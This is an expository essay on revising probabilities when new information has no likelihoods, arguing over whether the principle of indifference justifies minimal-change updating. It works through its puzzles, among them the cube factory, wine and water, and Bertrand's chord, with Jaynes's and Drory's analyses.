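# The principle of indifference as a reason for changing a prior as little as possible

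## What can a decision maker do with information that has no likelihoods?

Minimal-change updating is a rule for revising probabilities that conflict with new information. A person who follows it adopts the nearest probabilities that fit the information. Economists, philosophers and information theorists have proposed versions of the rule for information that Bayes' rule, the standard method, cannot handle. Some authors justify the rule by the principle of indifference (or principle of insufficient reason), which gives equal probability to possibilities that one has no reason to distinguish between. Whether this justification works is a question in epistemology and decision theory.

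### What Bayes' rule needs

A woman looks at a photograph of a face and gives a probability of 0.4 that the person is over 21. This is part of her prior μ, the probabilities she holds before she receives new information. A computer program then displays the message "more likely over 21". To use this message, she needs its likelihoods, which are the probabilities of receiving it if the person is over 21 and if the person is not. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports an experiment with a program whose likelihoods have been measured (a DGP is a data-generating process, here the process that produces the message). The program gave this message for 82.5% of the over-21 faces and 30% of the under-21 faces.

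Multiplying each prior probability by each likelihood gives four numbers:

| | Program says "over" | Program says "under" |
|---|---|---|
| Person is over 21 (0.4) | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Person is under 21 (0.6) | 0.18 | 0.42 |

Together they make up a joint prior, a prior over states of the world and possible messages at once. Once she has it, Bayes' rule is easy. The program said "over", so she strikes out the right-hand column and rescales the left-hand one to add up to one. Her new probability is 0.33/(0.33 + 0.18), or about 0.65. (This assumes that, given the person's true age, the program's errors have nothing to do with what she saw in the photograph herself.)

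Striking out the states that a message excludes can mislead a decision maker who ignores which other messages could have been received. Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities* illustrates this with the three-prisoners puzzle, among other examples. Two of the prisoners *a*, *b* and *c* will die, and *a* thinks each of the three is equally likely to survive. He asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer says "b". If *a* just strikes out the state in which *b* survives, his probability of surviving rises from 1/3 to 1/2. It would also have risen to 1/2 if the jailer had said "c", so by this reasoning *a* could have raised it without asking.

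Prisoner a has left out how the jailer picks a name when b and c are both going to die. Suppose that in this case he says "b" with probability q. After hearing "b", a should put his own chance of survival at q/(1 + q). That is 1/3 if the jailer tosses a coin, 1/2 if he says "b" whenever he truthfully can, and 0 if he says "b" only when he has to. The message and a's prior over who survives are the same in all three cases, so the answers differ only because the likelihoods do.

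### Messages without likelihoods

The prisoner can at least list what the jailer might say, but often nobody can do even that. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2025) gives some everyday examples: a treatment brought significant improvement in 80% of cases in an earlier trial; an urn of 100 balls holds between 30 and 50 green ones; candidate A is more likely to win than candidate B; an algorithm recommends one option from a menu. A patient may well have sensible prior beliefs about how a treatment will go for her. But to use Bayes' rule, she would also need a probability for every result that a trial might report, given each way her own treatment could turn out, and hardly anyone has those probabilities.

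The trial result also isn't an event. An event excludes some states, as "the treatment always helps" would exclude the state in which the patient does not improve. "It helps in 80% of cases" excludes none. Zhao illustrates the difference with a fair die in *Pseudo-Bayesian updating*. Someone who learns that the roll was not a 3, 4 or 5 can apply Bayes' rule, and gives 1/3 to each of the other faces. But if they learn instead that a 1 is at least as likely as a 3, 4 and 5 taken together, every face is still possible, so they can't apply the rule.

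Missing likelihoods are a bigger problem when the information is surprising. In another of Zhao's examples, Alice believes a new virus is less contagious than SARS, then sees her neighbour, a respected doctor, taking precautions at least as strict as in the SARS years. She understands well enough what this means, but she never had a probability for the neighbour's precautions in each state of the world. *Learning from a Black Box* (Ke, Wu and Zhao, 2022) makes a similar point about recommendations from a source whose workings the receiver does not understand. The most informative recommendations are often ones for which nobody had a likelihood. The paper's example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which many observers at first took for a likely mistake.

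The decision maker could make up likelihoods on the spot, but then Bayes' rule would not constrain her much. Dominiak and colleagues prove that almost any way of updating is Bayes' rule for some choice of likelihoods. The main condition is that when she learns an event, she lowers the probability of every state outside it and of no state inside it. Likelihoods invented after the fact can therefore support nearly any conclusion. This problem does not arise for someone who already has opinions about how the source works, because those opinions give her likelihoods.

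### The information set and its nearest member

The decision maker can instead represent what she has learned directly as a restriction on her probabilities. The information set I is the set of all probability distributions π compatible with what she has learned.

| What she learns | What π must satisfy to be in I |
|---|---|
| E happened | π(E) = 1 |
| E has probability 0.8 | π(E) = 0.8 |
| E has a probability between 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.3 ≤ π(E) ≤ 0.5 |
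| A is at least as likely as B | π(A) ≥ π(B) |
| Option a is the best on the menu | a has the highest expected utility under π |

The table also includes ordinary events, as the special case in which some event gets probability 1. The entries in the right-hand column already involve a good deal of interpretation. A patient who turns "80% of cases in an earlier trial" into π(improvement) = 0.8 has decided to trust the trial and to regard herself as a typical patient. The set of compatible beliefs can also leave something out. Ke and colleagues construct two recommendations that have the same set, but a decision maker may still respond to them differently.

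Under minimal-change updating, the decision maker adopts the member of I that is nearest to her prior. Dominiak and colleagues call this Inertial Updating and build it from the assumptions that she accepts the information, so her new beliefs lie in I, and that she otherwise stays as close as she can to her prior. If her prior is already in I, she keeps it. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) defines rational updating itself as a move to the closest posterior consistent with the evidence.

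In the photograph example, if "more likely over 21" means that over 21 has probability at least 1/2, minimal change moves a prior of 0.4 to 0.5, whereas Bayes' rule gave 0.65. Minimal change leaves a prior of 0.6 where it is because the message already agrees with her. Bayes' rule with the measured likelihoods would treat that agreement as evidence and raise the 0.6 to 0.80.

People seem to move only part of the way from their old belief to the nearest compatible one. In the experiment of Kovach and colleagues, 377 US residents each judged 160 photographs before and after seeing the program's recommendation, which gave 60,252 usable pairs of beliefs. The two beliefs were identical in 78.6% of pairs. Participants who had given "over 21" a probability of 0.1 or less and then read "more likely over 21" raised it from 0.025 to 0.318 on average. For a prior of 0.025, Bayes' rule gives only about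 0.07 and minimal change gives 0.5. A mixture of the old belief and the nearest compatible one, with an estimated weight of 0.44 on the old belief, gives 0.29. This mixture also predicted new data better than a flexible, distorted version of Bayes' rule.

The experimenters gave about half of the participants the likelihoods, and this half updated in much the same way as the rest. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people fall back on minimal change when they lack likelihoods. Even if it did, that would be a fact about what people do, and a justification has to be about what they should do.

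### The treatment example

The patient's treatment can bring no improvement, partial improvement or complete improvement, and her prior for these states, in that order, is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Her prior probability of improvement, partial or complete, is therefore 0.5. She then learns that the probability of improvement is 0.8.

The obvious adjustment is proportional. She multiplies the probability of no improvement by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and the probabilities of partial and complete improvement by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so her new beliefs are (0.2, 0.48, 0.32). Partial improvement is still one and a half times as likely as complete improvement. That seems right, since the trial result as she heard it gave no information about how improvement divides into partial and complete.

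This is Jeffrey's rule, after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. When an event E gets a new probability α, rescale proportionally inside E and inside its complement:

- for a state s in E, new(s) = α × μ(s)/μ(E);
- for a state s outside E, new(s) = (1 − α) × μ(s)/(1 − μ(E)).

With α = 1 the rule becomes ordinary conditioning on an event, and the patient would end up at (0, 0.6, 0.4). Jeffrey's rule does not need a distance, but it does need new probabilities for events that divide up the states, and a comparison such as "A is at least as likely as B" does not determine them. *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* (2014) starts from evidence of this kind, which neither conditioning nor Jeffrey's rule can handle. To use such evidence, the decision maker needs some measure of distance that defines "nearest".

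### Measuring the change

Four definitions cover most of the literature. In each of them the sum runs over the states.

- **Squared (Euclidean) distance** is Σ (new − prior)². It measures absolute differences, so a move from 0.01 to 0.06 counts exactly as much as a move from 0.50 to 0.55.
- **Relative entropy** is D(new‖prior) = Σ new × ln(new/prior). It measures the average logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, with the new probabilities as weights.
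- **Inverse relative entropy** is D(prior‖new) = Σ prior × ln(prior/new). It measures the average logarithm of the ratio of old to new probability, with the prior probabilities as weights.
- **An f-divergence** is Σ prior × f(new/prior), where f is a strictly convex function with f(1) = 0. It measures how far the ratios of new to old probability depart from 1. Taking f(x) = x ln x gives relative entropy, and f(x) = −ln x gives the inverse.

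Most of these measures are distances only in a loose sense. The two relative entropies generally change value when the new and prior probabilities are swapped, and they can violate the triangle inequality, which requires that a detour never be shorter than the direct route. In *Inertial Updating*, Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023) use the word "distance" for convenience and require only that the prior be closer to itself than anything else is.

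Here are three of the patient's options, all of which give improvement a probability of 0.8:

| New beliefs | Squared distance | Relative entropy | Inverse relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.48, 0.32), Jeffrey's rule | 0.1368 | 0.1927 | 0.2231 |
| (0.2, 0.45, 0.35), 0.15 added to each | 0.1350 | 0.1951 | 0.2246 |
| (0.2, 0.40, 0.40), even split | 0.1400 | 0.2091 | 0.2332 |

Jeffrey's rule changes the prior less as measured by both entropies, and the equal addition changes it less as measured by squared distance. The probabilities of partial and complete improvement must add up to 0.8, and because f is convex, an f-divergence is smallest when both grow by the same factor, as they do under Jeffrey's rule. Dominiak and colleagues prove that every f-divergence gives Jeffrey's rule whenever the information is a new probability for a single event.

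Squared distance does badly even when Bayes' rule applies. If the patient learns that improvement is certain, minimising squared distance takes her to (0, 0.55, 0.45) instead of the Bayesian (0, 0.6, 0.4). The f-divergences give the Bayesian answer. Inverse relative entropy is infinite when a state goes from positive probability to zero, but one can let the probability of improvement approach 1 and take the limit.

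Two people with the same prior who learn the same comparison can arrive at different posteriors if they minimise different f-divergences.

"Kullback–Leibler divergence" can mean either of the two relative entropies. Zhao shows that a certain cautious way of updating on comparisons amounts to minimising Kullback–Leibler divergence, meaning the inverse, D(prior‖new). *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) uses the same name for D(new‖prior), which much of the maximum entropy tradition minimises. *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin* calls D(new‖prior) Kullback–Leibler divergence and D(prior‖new) inverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, but many authors don't make this distinction. Readers can tell which is meant by checking which distribution supplies the weights.

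### Why the nearest?

The trial is compatible with infinitely many distributions that give improvement a probability of 0.8, including (0.2, 0.79, 0.01) as well as the patient's new beliefs. A measure of distance only identifies which of them is nearest to the prior. The patient needs some other reason to adopt the nearest one, even though it is appealing.

Dominiak and colleagues suggest in a footnote that minimal change "may be interpreted as an implication of the principle of insufficient reason". On this reading, the decision maker changes her prior as little as she can because she has no way to assign likelihoods to the members of I. But does having no reason to prefer another distribution make the nearest one right?

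## What does the principle of indifference say, and to which list of possibilities?

The principle of insufficient reason began as a rule for setting probabilities, not for changing them. Eva's *Principles of Indifference* (2019) states it for a partition, meaning a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. If a person has no relevant evidence about which of the n possibilities is true, she should give each a probability of 1/n. Suppose a bag holds one counter, and all a woman knows about its colour is that it is red, blue or green. With those three colours as her list, she gives red a probability of 1/3. Most objections to the principle start from the fact that she could have used a different list.

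### How the principle got its name

Jacob Bernoulli's *Ars conjectandi* (1713) treats the balls in an urn as equally likely to be drawn because nothing favours one ball over another. Bernoulli knew a good deal about his examples, such as how many balls of each colour the urn held, or that the faces of a die were alike and its weight even. He did not think anyone could list equally possible cases for diseases or the weather, and for these he proposed using records of past outcomes.

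In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, translated in 1902), Laplace defined probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of possible cases, provided that the cases are equally possible, meaning that we are equally uncertain about them. The judgement that a die's faces are equally possible now rested on a person's uncertainty and no longer on the die itself, so someone who had never inspected the die could make it too.

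According to a short history, Longwood University's *The Principle of Indifference*, Johannes von Kries was the first to state this as a principle in its own right. In 1886 he called cases equally possible when our present knowledge gives us no reason to think one more probable than another, and he named this the principle of insufficient reason. His own theory, in *Principles of the Probability Calculus*, does not rely on it. John Maynard Keynes found the name clumsy and changed it to "principle of indifference" in his 1921 treatise on probability. In the same chapter he listed the contradictions the principle leads to and tried to repair it.

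### A fair coin and two unknown players

Knowing that two chances are equal is different from knowing nothing about them. Laplace, in *Mémoire sur les probabilités* (1781), compared a coin whose two faces are exactly alike with two players, A and B, of unknown skill. Heads has a probability of 1/2 because the faces are alike, and a win for A in the next game also has a probability of 1/2 because we have no reason to think either player is stronger.

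The difference comes out when they play more than once. Suppose the stronger player wins each game with probability (1 + α)/2 and the weaker with probability (1 − α)/2, and nobody knows which is which. The probability that A wins the first n games is then the average of two cases:

P = ½ × [((1 + α)/2)ⁿ + ((1 − α)/2)ⁿ]

With α = 0.6, the stronger player wins 80% of games. A's probability of winning the first two is (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34, while two heads in a row have a probability of 0.25. For ten in a row, the probabilities are about 0.054 and 0.001. Once A has won the first game, A's probability of winning the second rises to 0.68, whereas a fair coin that has just landed heads still has a probability of 0.5 of landing heads again. So two people can both give 1/2 to the next game but disagree about how likely a run of wins is and how much one result should change the prediction for the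 next.

Sinn (1980), in *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason*, derives from two axioms of expected utility theory that someone who knows which states are possible, but nothing about how plausible each one is, must act as if they knew for certain that all the states had the same objective probability. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects that going from unknown probabilities to known ones is an achievement, and that indifference principles make it trivial.

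For a bet on a single game, Sinn's conclusion does little harm, because the fair price is the same either way. It matters more when the states are whole series of games. Dividing the probability equally among the four possible results of two games (AA, AB, BA, BB) gives AA a probability of 1/4. Laplace was instead indifferent about which player is stronger, and his probability for AA is above 1/4 whenever the players' skills differ. He applied the principle just as faithfully, but to a different list of possibilities.

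### Red or not red

The woman with the bag can get into the same trouble over one counter:

1. The counter is red or it is not red. She has no evidence for either, so red has a probability of 1/2.
2. The counter is red, blue or green. She has no evidence for any of these, so red has a probability of 1/3.
3. Both results concern the same proposition and the same evidence, so 1/2 = 1/3.

She can also reach a contradiction with two-way lists alone. Step 1 works equally well for blue and for green, which gives each of the three colours a probability of 1/2. These add up to 3/2, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities can't add up to more than 1. Norton sets out this version in *Problems for Probability*, using Keynes's own example of the colour of an unseen book.

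Within any one list, the equal probabilities add up to 1 and are consistent. The contradiction arises only when the principle is applied to two lists, and the principle as stated covers both. Van Fraassen regards it as settled that the principle does not fix probabilities uniquely.

A natural response is that the woman does have relevant evidence, because "not red" covers two colours. Keynes raised a similar case about countries. If we know nothing about their populations, the principle makes a man as likely to come from Great Britain as from France, and as likely to come from Ireland as from France, so he is twice as likely to come from the British Isles as from France. But the principle also makes him as likely to come from the British Isles as from France. Keynes thought it implausible here that the number of named parts should count as evidence about where a man comes from, but his own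 repair of the principle lets the number of parts matter if they are of the right kind.

### Keynes's condition: possibilities that do not split

Keynes first made "no reason" more exact by requiring the relevant evidence to be symmetrical between the alternatives. No rule determines which evidence is relevant, so someone has to judge. We ignore the colour of the balls in an urn because we judge that it makes no difference to which ball comes out. If we were using a magnet, and knew that the black balls were iron and the white ones tin, we would judge the colour relevant.

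He then added a condition on the list. An alternative is divisible if, as far as we know, it amounts to "one or the other" of two further alternatives which

- have the same form as the original ones,
- exclude each other, and
- are both possible.

The principle does not apply to a list that contains a divisible alternative. "The counter is not red" is divisible because it amounts to "the counter is blue or the counter is green", and both of these have the form "the counter is such-and-such a colour". So the principle does not apply to the two-way list, but it does apply to the three-way list, where red gets 1/3. *On the Principle of Indifference* (2012), a defence of the classical theory of probability, uses this condition to rule out "spade or not a spade" as a list for a pack of cards, so the probability of a spade is the usual 1/4.

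The condition works well for cards, where everyone agrees what the units are. For colours, it depends on how the phrase "of the same form" is read. A painter might count scarlet and crimson as two colours, as different from each other as blue is from green. Her list then has four members, and red, meaning scarlet or crimson, gets 1/2, though she knows no more about the counter than the woman does. Keynes could reply that red is now divisible and that she must go on dividing. But shades of colour can be divided without end, and Keynes accepted that the principle gives no answer where no indivisible alternatives exist. His treatment of the countries has the same weakness, since it works if "country" is defined so that no country contains two others, and the result depends largely on that definition.

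The principle is also difficult to apply where the units are clear. Someone draws two balls from an urn that contains black and white balls in unknown proportions. One list has the four possible sequences of colours, and another has the three possible numbers of black balls.

| First and second ball | Equal shares for the sequences | Equal shares for the numbers of black balls |
|---|---|---|
| Black, black | 1/4 | 1/3 |
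| Black, white | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| White, black | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| White, white | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Probability that the second is black if the first was | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Keynes's condition favours the sequences, since "one black ball" can happen in two ways and "two black balls" in only one. But a person who starts from equal shares for the sequences learns nothing about later draws from earlier ones. After 99 black balls in a row, she still gives black a probability of 1/2 on the hundredth draw. If she had started from equal shares for the numbers of black balls, she would give it 100/101. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap preferred the numbers for this reason.

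*On the Principle of Indifference* finds Carnap's choice hard to defend as logic. He picked the list for the results it gives, and he had proved that infinitely many other assignments also allow learning. Giving the numbers equal probabilities also produces learning where there should be none, for instance when we know that half the balls are black and put each one back after drawing it. These points seem to damage the principle more than they damage either list. We want to learn from the draws when the urn's contents are unknown but not when they are known, and "no reason to prefer" does not distinguish the two cases.

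Gallow (2023), in *Indifference to anti-Humean chances*, counts Keynes among the defenders of a weaker principle, which gives equal probability only to propositions on which the evidence is symmetrical. The stronger principle, which Richard Pettigrew defends on grounds of caution about the worst case, adds that a person with no evidence should treat every possibility she recognises as symmetrical in this way. The weaker principle need not lead to contradictions, but it can't assign probabilities from ignorance alone, because someone has to establish the symmetry first.

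### The finest list

A simpler proposal is to always use the most detailed list. People learn to do this with coins. Laplace describes a dispute with the mathematician d'Alembert about the probability of at least one head in two throws. D'Alembert counted three cases: heads on the first throw (which makes a second unnecessary), tails then heads, and tails twice. Two of the three include a head, so he got 2/3. Laplace counted all four outcomes of the two throws and got 3/4. He pointed out that heads on the first throw has a probability of 1/2, while each of d'Alembert's other cases has a probability of only 1/4.

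Laplace was right, but he relied on what he knew about coins. To show how much this knowledge matters, Norton supposes that two coins are on display and nobody tells us how they got there. If a collector laid them out to show both sides of a rare coin, one head and one tail is nearly certain, but the four-way list gives this result a probability of only 1/2. We can't defend that figure by pointing to independent throws, because we don't know whether anyone threw the coins.

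The 2012 defence of the classical theory applies the same strategy to a biased coin, where "heads" and "tails" look like the finest list. Its example is a machine that launches a coin at one of ten speeds, starting with either side up, which gives twenty possible throws. A fair coin lands heads on ten of them and a coin biased towards heads on more, so treating the twenty throws as equally likely correctly makes heads more likely than tails for the biased coin. This explains bias well, but it doesn't justify the principle, because we still need a reason to treat the ten speeds as equally likely. If the speed can vary continuously, there is no finest list, and the answer depends on how we measure speed.

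Norton also gives a case with no continuous quantity. Thirteen squares form a diamond, in rows of 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1, and the columns have the same lengths. Someone has chosen one square, and we don't know how. If the five rows are equally probable, the top and bottom squares each have a probability of 1/5, since each is a whole row. Both squares lie in the middle column, so that column has a probability of at least 2/5. But if the five columns are equally probable, the middle column has a probability of only 1/5. A quarter turn of the diamond changes rows into columns, so neither list is more natural than the other.

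Someone who insists on the finest list gives each square a probability of 1/13 and the middle column 5/13. This is consistent, but it gives the top row 1/13 and the middle row 5/13, although we had no reason to prefer one row to another. These probabilities are right if the chooser picks a square at random, but not if the chooser picks a row first. We know nothing about the chooser, so if we insist on squares, we assume something about how the choice was made.

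One could also let each person use her own list of the possibilities she recognises. The painter and the woman with the bag may then both be reasonable, and neither contradicts herself. But they have the same evidence, so the difference between 1/2 and 1/3 comes from their vocabularies.

### Comparisons instead of numbers

Norton thinks the mistake is to express indifference by equal probabilities. He keeps the other idea in Keynes's statement, that we should not prefer one possibility to another without a reason. For complete ignorance, he proposes a single degree of support for every proposition that logic leaves open, including "blue" and "blue or green". Such degrees cannot be probabilities, since the degree for "blue or green" is not the sum of the degrees for "blue" and "green".

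Eva puts this in terms of comparative confidence, in which a person judges only that she is more confident in one proposition than in another, or equally confident in both. Suppose the woman is equally confident in all the members of every list. She is then as confident in red as in not red, and as confident in red as in blue, so she is as confident in blue as in not red, which means "blue or green". These judgments are consistent, but they affect how she bets. She might be offered a choice between a free ticket that pays a million dollars if the counter is blue and a one-cent ticket that pays the same if it is blue or green. If she won't pay to exchange bets on propositions in which she is equally confident, she takes the free ticket. Eva considers this deeply irrational. Norton could answer that his degrees measure support by evidence and are not meant to guide bets, but then they are of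 little use to someone who has to decide.

Eva proposes instead that a person without evidence should make no comparison between the members of a list. The woman does not compare red with not red, or red with blue. She can still be more confident in "blue or green" than in blue, because lacking a comparison, unlike equal confidence, is not transitive.

In fact she has to be more confident in it. Eva proves that, for someone with no evidence about any open question, the only possible ranking is the one that logic gives: she is at least as confident in q as in p exactly when p entails q. Besides standard conditions on rankings, the proof needs only the assumption that someone who is at least as confident in q as in p is also at least as confident in not-p as in not-q. Suppose she ranks q at least as high as p although p does not entail q. Then:

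1. "p and not-q" is possible.
2. By the assumption, she ranks not-p at least as high as not-q.
3. She ranks not-q at least as high as "p and not-q", which entails it.
4. So she has compared not-p with "p and not-q". But these are two members of the list "p and q", "p and not-q", "not-p", and she was supposed to make no comparison between them.

Eva's reply does the most to remove the need for a privileged list. Eva assumes a fixed language, but adding new words to it does not change which of the old propositions entail which, so the painter and the woman agree about every proposition they share. However, the woman then has no probability for red, not even a rough one. To get from her ranking back to 1/3, she would have to choose a list again.

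She would also learn very little. Eva uses a revision rule that *Comparative Learning* (Eva 2023) studies further. Under this rule, a person who learns e ranks q against p as she previously ranked "e and q" against "e and p". If she ranked propositions only by entailment before, she still does so afterwards, now taking e as given. Eva's examples of successful learning all start from further judgements. In one, an urn holds either only green marbles or marbles of which a tenth are green, and the first marble drawn is green. This supports "only green" because the person already ranked "only green, and a green draw" above "a tenth green, and a green draw". For someone with probabilities, that ranking requires "only green" to have had a probability above 1/11 before the draw, and ignorance alone gives her no reason to think it did.

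## Why does the answer change when the same quantity is measured differently?

One can hope to find the right list of possibilities for playing cards, or even coloured counters, but a quantity that varies continuously, such as a length, has no finest list. The usual way to apply the principle of indifference to such a quantity is to give equal probability to intervals of equal size, which produces a uniform distribution. But intervals that are equal on one scale can be unequal on another, and then the same event gets different probabilities depending on the scale used, a problem called parametrisation dependence.

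### The cube factory

A factory makes iron cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If that is all we know, how probable is it that a cube's side is at most 1 cm? Van Fraassen (1989), in *Indifference*, uses this case to show how simple an example can make the principle fail. If we take 2 cm as the unit of length, the sides range from 0 to 1 and the question becomes how probable it is that a side is at most 1/2.

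| Quantity taken as uniform | What "side at most 1/2" means on this scale | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Side | Side at most 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | Area at most 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Volume | Volume at most 1/8 | 1/8 |

With the coloured counter, one list was more detailed than another. Here each side length goes with exactly one face area and one volume, so none of the descriptions is finer than the others. Rounding the measurements doesn't help. A ruler and a balance with a hundred equal marks each both give a hundred readings. Dividing the probability equally among the ruler's readings gives an answer of 1/2, while dividing it equally among the balance's readings gives about 1/8, because weight is proportional to volume.

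The disagreement follows from the formula for changing variables. Let p(x) be the density of a quantity x, meaning its probability per unit of x, and let y be another quantity that always rises or always falls as x rises. A small interval of x and the matching interval of y contain the same cubes, so they must have the same probability. The density of y is therefore

q(y) = p(x) × |dx/dy|

If the density p of x is constant, the density q of y is constant only when dx/dy is constant, which means that y = a + bx for constants a and b. Changing from centimetres to inches therefore keeps the density constant, but squaring does not. When the side s is uniform, the face area A = s² has the density 1/(2√A), which is much higher for small areas than for large ones, so a person who is indifferent about the side is not indifferent about the area.

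If sⁿ is uniform between 0 and 1, where s is the length of a cube's side, the probability that the side is at most 1/2 is (1/2)ⁿ. Different positive values of n give every probability strictly between 0 and 1 (n = 0.15 gives about 0.9). We can rule out powers like 0.15 because nobody measures cubes that way, but people do measure sides, areas and volumes. To choose among these, we would have to know something about the factory, such as whether its machines vary the length of a cut or the amount of iron they pour.

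Being indifferent between the three answers and averaging them gives 7/24, but this result depends on which scales are listed. Adding weight as a fourth scale changes the average to 1/4, and someone who objects that weight and volume are really the same scale is already deciding which differences count.

Most writers reply that the question is ill-posed until someone says which quantity is uniform. Van Fraassen answers that accepting this reply means giving up the principle, which was supposed to tell us which quantity is uniform when the problem doesn't specify it.

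### Wine and water

A defender might say that the side is the basic quantity and that we only calculate areas and volumes from it. This defence can't be used for a puzzle by the mathematician Richard von Mises. A glass holds a mixture with at least a third as much wine as water, and at most three times as much. How probable is it that there is at most twice as much wine as water?

- If the ratio of wine to water is uniform between 1/3 and 3, the probability is (2 − 1/3)/(3 − 1/3) = 5/8.
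- The ratio of water to wine also lies between 1/3 and 3, and it has to be at least 1/2. If this ratio is uniform, the probability is (3 − 1/2)/(3 − 1/3) = 15/16.

Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, considers this the strongest kind of case against the principle, provided the range is symmetrical, as it is here. Swapping the words "wine" and "water" turns the ratio of wine to water into the ratio of water to wine, and vice versa, so any reason for preferring one ratio is an equally good reason for preferring the other. Von Mises's own range, from equal amounts to twice as much of one liquid, was not symmetrical.

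In fact the symmetry rules out both. If wine and water are on a par, "no more wine than water" must have a probability of 1/2. A uniform ratio of wine to water gives it 1/4, and a uniform ratio of water to wine gives it 3/4. Norton expresses the full requirement as an equation for the density of the ratio x, p(1/x) × (1/x) = p(x) × x, which a constant density does not satisfy. Many other densities do, and they can disagree with each other:

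| Quantity taken as uniform | No more wine than water | At most twice as much wine as water |
|---|---|---|
| Wine divided by water | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Water divided by wine | 0.75 | 0.938 |
| Wine as a share of the whole | 0.5 | 0.833 |
| Logarithm of wine divided by water | 0.5 | 0.815 |

Van Fraassen explains that, for a quantity that is always positive, a uniform distribution over its logarithm is the only choice that does not depend on the unit of measurement. This choice also gives consistent answers when the quantity is raised to a power, because the logarithm of sⁿ is n times the logarithm of s. Suppose the factory's cubes have sides between 1 and 3 cm. The probability that a side is at most 2 cm is then ln 2/ln 3, or about 0.63, and the probability that a face is at most 4 cm² is ln 4/ln 9, which is the same number.

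Making the logarithm uniform does not solve the cube factory problem for the original cubes, which could be as small as you like. The logarithm of the side then has no lower limit, and no uniform distribution covers an infinite range. The philosopher Peter Milne pointed out that the method also fails for the glass of wine and water. The share of wine in the mixture is a positive quantity too, so by the same reasoning its logarithm should be uniform. The probability of "no more wine than water" is then 0.63, but it is 0.5 if the logarithm of the ratio is uniform. The results differ because a uniform logarithm stays uniform when the quantity is multiplied by a constant or raised to a power, but converting the ratio to the share also requires addition.

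Norton also questions the argument about units, which assumes that someone who measures a time in minutes and someone who measures it in seconds are in the same state of knowledge. But both know that the number in seconds will be sixty times as large as the number in minutes, so their situations are not exactly alike.

### Bertrand's chord

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known puzzle of this kind in 1889. Draw a circle and an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on it. Someone now draws a chord, a straight line between two points of the circle, at random. How probable is it that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle? This happens exactly when the midpoint of the chord is less than half a radius from the centre. Bertrand gave three answers:

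- **1/3**, if one end of the chord is fixed and the other is uniform around the circumference. The chord is long when the other end falls in the third of the circumference opposite the fixed end.
- **1/2**, if the distance between the chord and the centre is uniform.
- **1/4**, if the midpoint is uniform over the area of the circle. The midpoints of the long chords fill an inner circle with half the radius, and so a quarter of the area.

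The answers 1/2 and 1/4 differ for the same reason as those for side length and face area, since the area within a distance r of the centre grows as r². But in the chord puzzle, a defender of the principle can appeal to symmetries that the factory lacked. A circle looks the same from every direction, and its size and position should not affect the answer.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes used them to argue that the question has one right answer. Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, agrees that indifference between events is unreliable and proposes indifference between problems instead. If the statement of a problem leaves something open, and the problem has a definite answer, then the answer can't depend on what was left open. Mathematicians call a set of changes of this kind, such as all rotations, a transformation group. Jaynes imagines someone tossing long straws onto a circle of radius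 R on the floor, and reasons as follows:

1. The problem does not mention the direction from which we look. The probability of finding a midpoint near a given place must therefore depend only on that place's distance from the centre.
2. It does not mention the size of the circle. A straw that crosses a smaller circle with the same centre makes a chord in both, and the chords of the small circle must follow a scaled-down version of the distribution for the large one. This requires the probability of a midpoint within a distance r of the centre to be (r/R)^q, for some positive number q.
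3. It does not mention the position of the circle. The same straw can cross two circles that are slightly displaced from each other, and both must have the same distribution. This requires q = 1.

The probability of a long chord is (1/2)^q, and step 3 sets q = 1, so the answer is 1/2. The cube factory gave the same formula with n in place of q, but there we had nothing like step 3 to fix the exponent. Choosing the chord's endpoints uniformly on the circle fails at step 2. Choosing its midpoint uniformly inside the circle gives q = 2, which fails at step 3.

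Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then tossed broom straws onto a circle five inches across. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses agreed closely with the prediction. Jaynes attributes this result to the thrower's lack of skill, not to our ignorance of how the straws will fall. Any other distribution would have to differ between neighbouring circles, and someone who can't be sure of hitting a circle can hardly produce a different pattern on each.

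### The same symmetries, three answers

Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, derives all three of Bertrand's answers from Jaynes's own requirements. One requirement is that the position of the circle must not matter, but we can turn this into an equation only if we know how someone selects the chord. If we move the circle under a fallen straw, the line stays where it is and the chord gets a new midpoint. If someone instead throws a dart and draws the chord whose midpoint is where the dart landed, moving the circle leaves the midpoint where it is but changes the chord. The requirement then gives q = 2 and a probability of 1/4.

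Drory gets 1/3 by using a spinner. The experimenter starts at the centre, walks in the direction of the first spin until reaching the circumference, and spins again for the direction of the chord. This procedure involves only angles, so the size and position of the circle don't restrict the probabilities. But it doesn't matter which way the experimenter faces before each spin, so both angles must be uniformly distributed.

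Drory also did an experiment that, like Jaynes's, selects the chord directly. He balanced a pointed stick on a randomly chosen point of the circumference and let it fall. In 700 attempts it fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of these chords were longer than the side of the triangle. The expected number is 121 if the probability is 1/3 and about 182 if it is 1/2. Both experiments came out as predicted, but each tested a particular way of selecting chords, and Bertrand's question doesn't specify one.

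Jaynes wrote that picturing the problem with straws does "no violence to the problem". Drory reports that the philosopher Nicholas Shackel disagrees, because choosing a physical procedure already changes the question. Shackel also has a technical objection to the answer 1/4, because a midpoint at the centre belongs to every diameter and so does not select a single chord. Drory therefore excludes diameters, which leaves the three answers unchanged.

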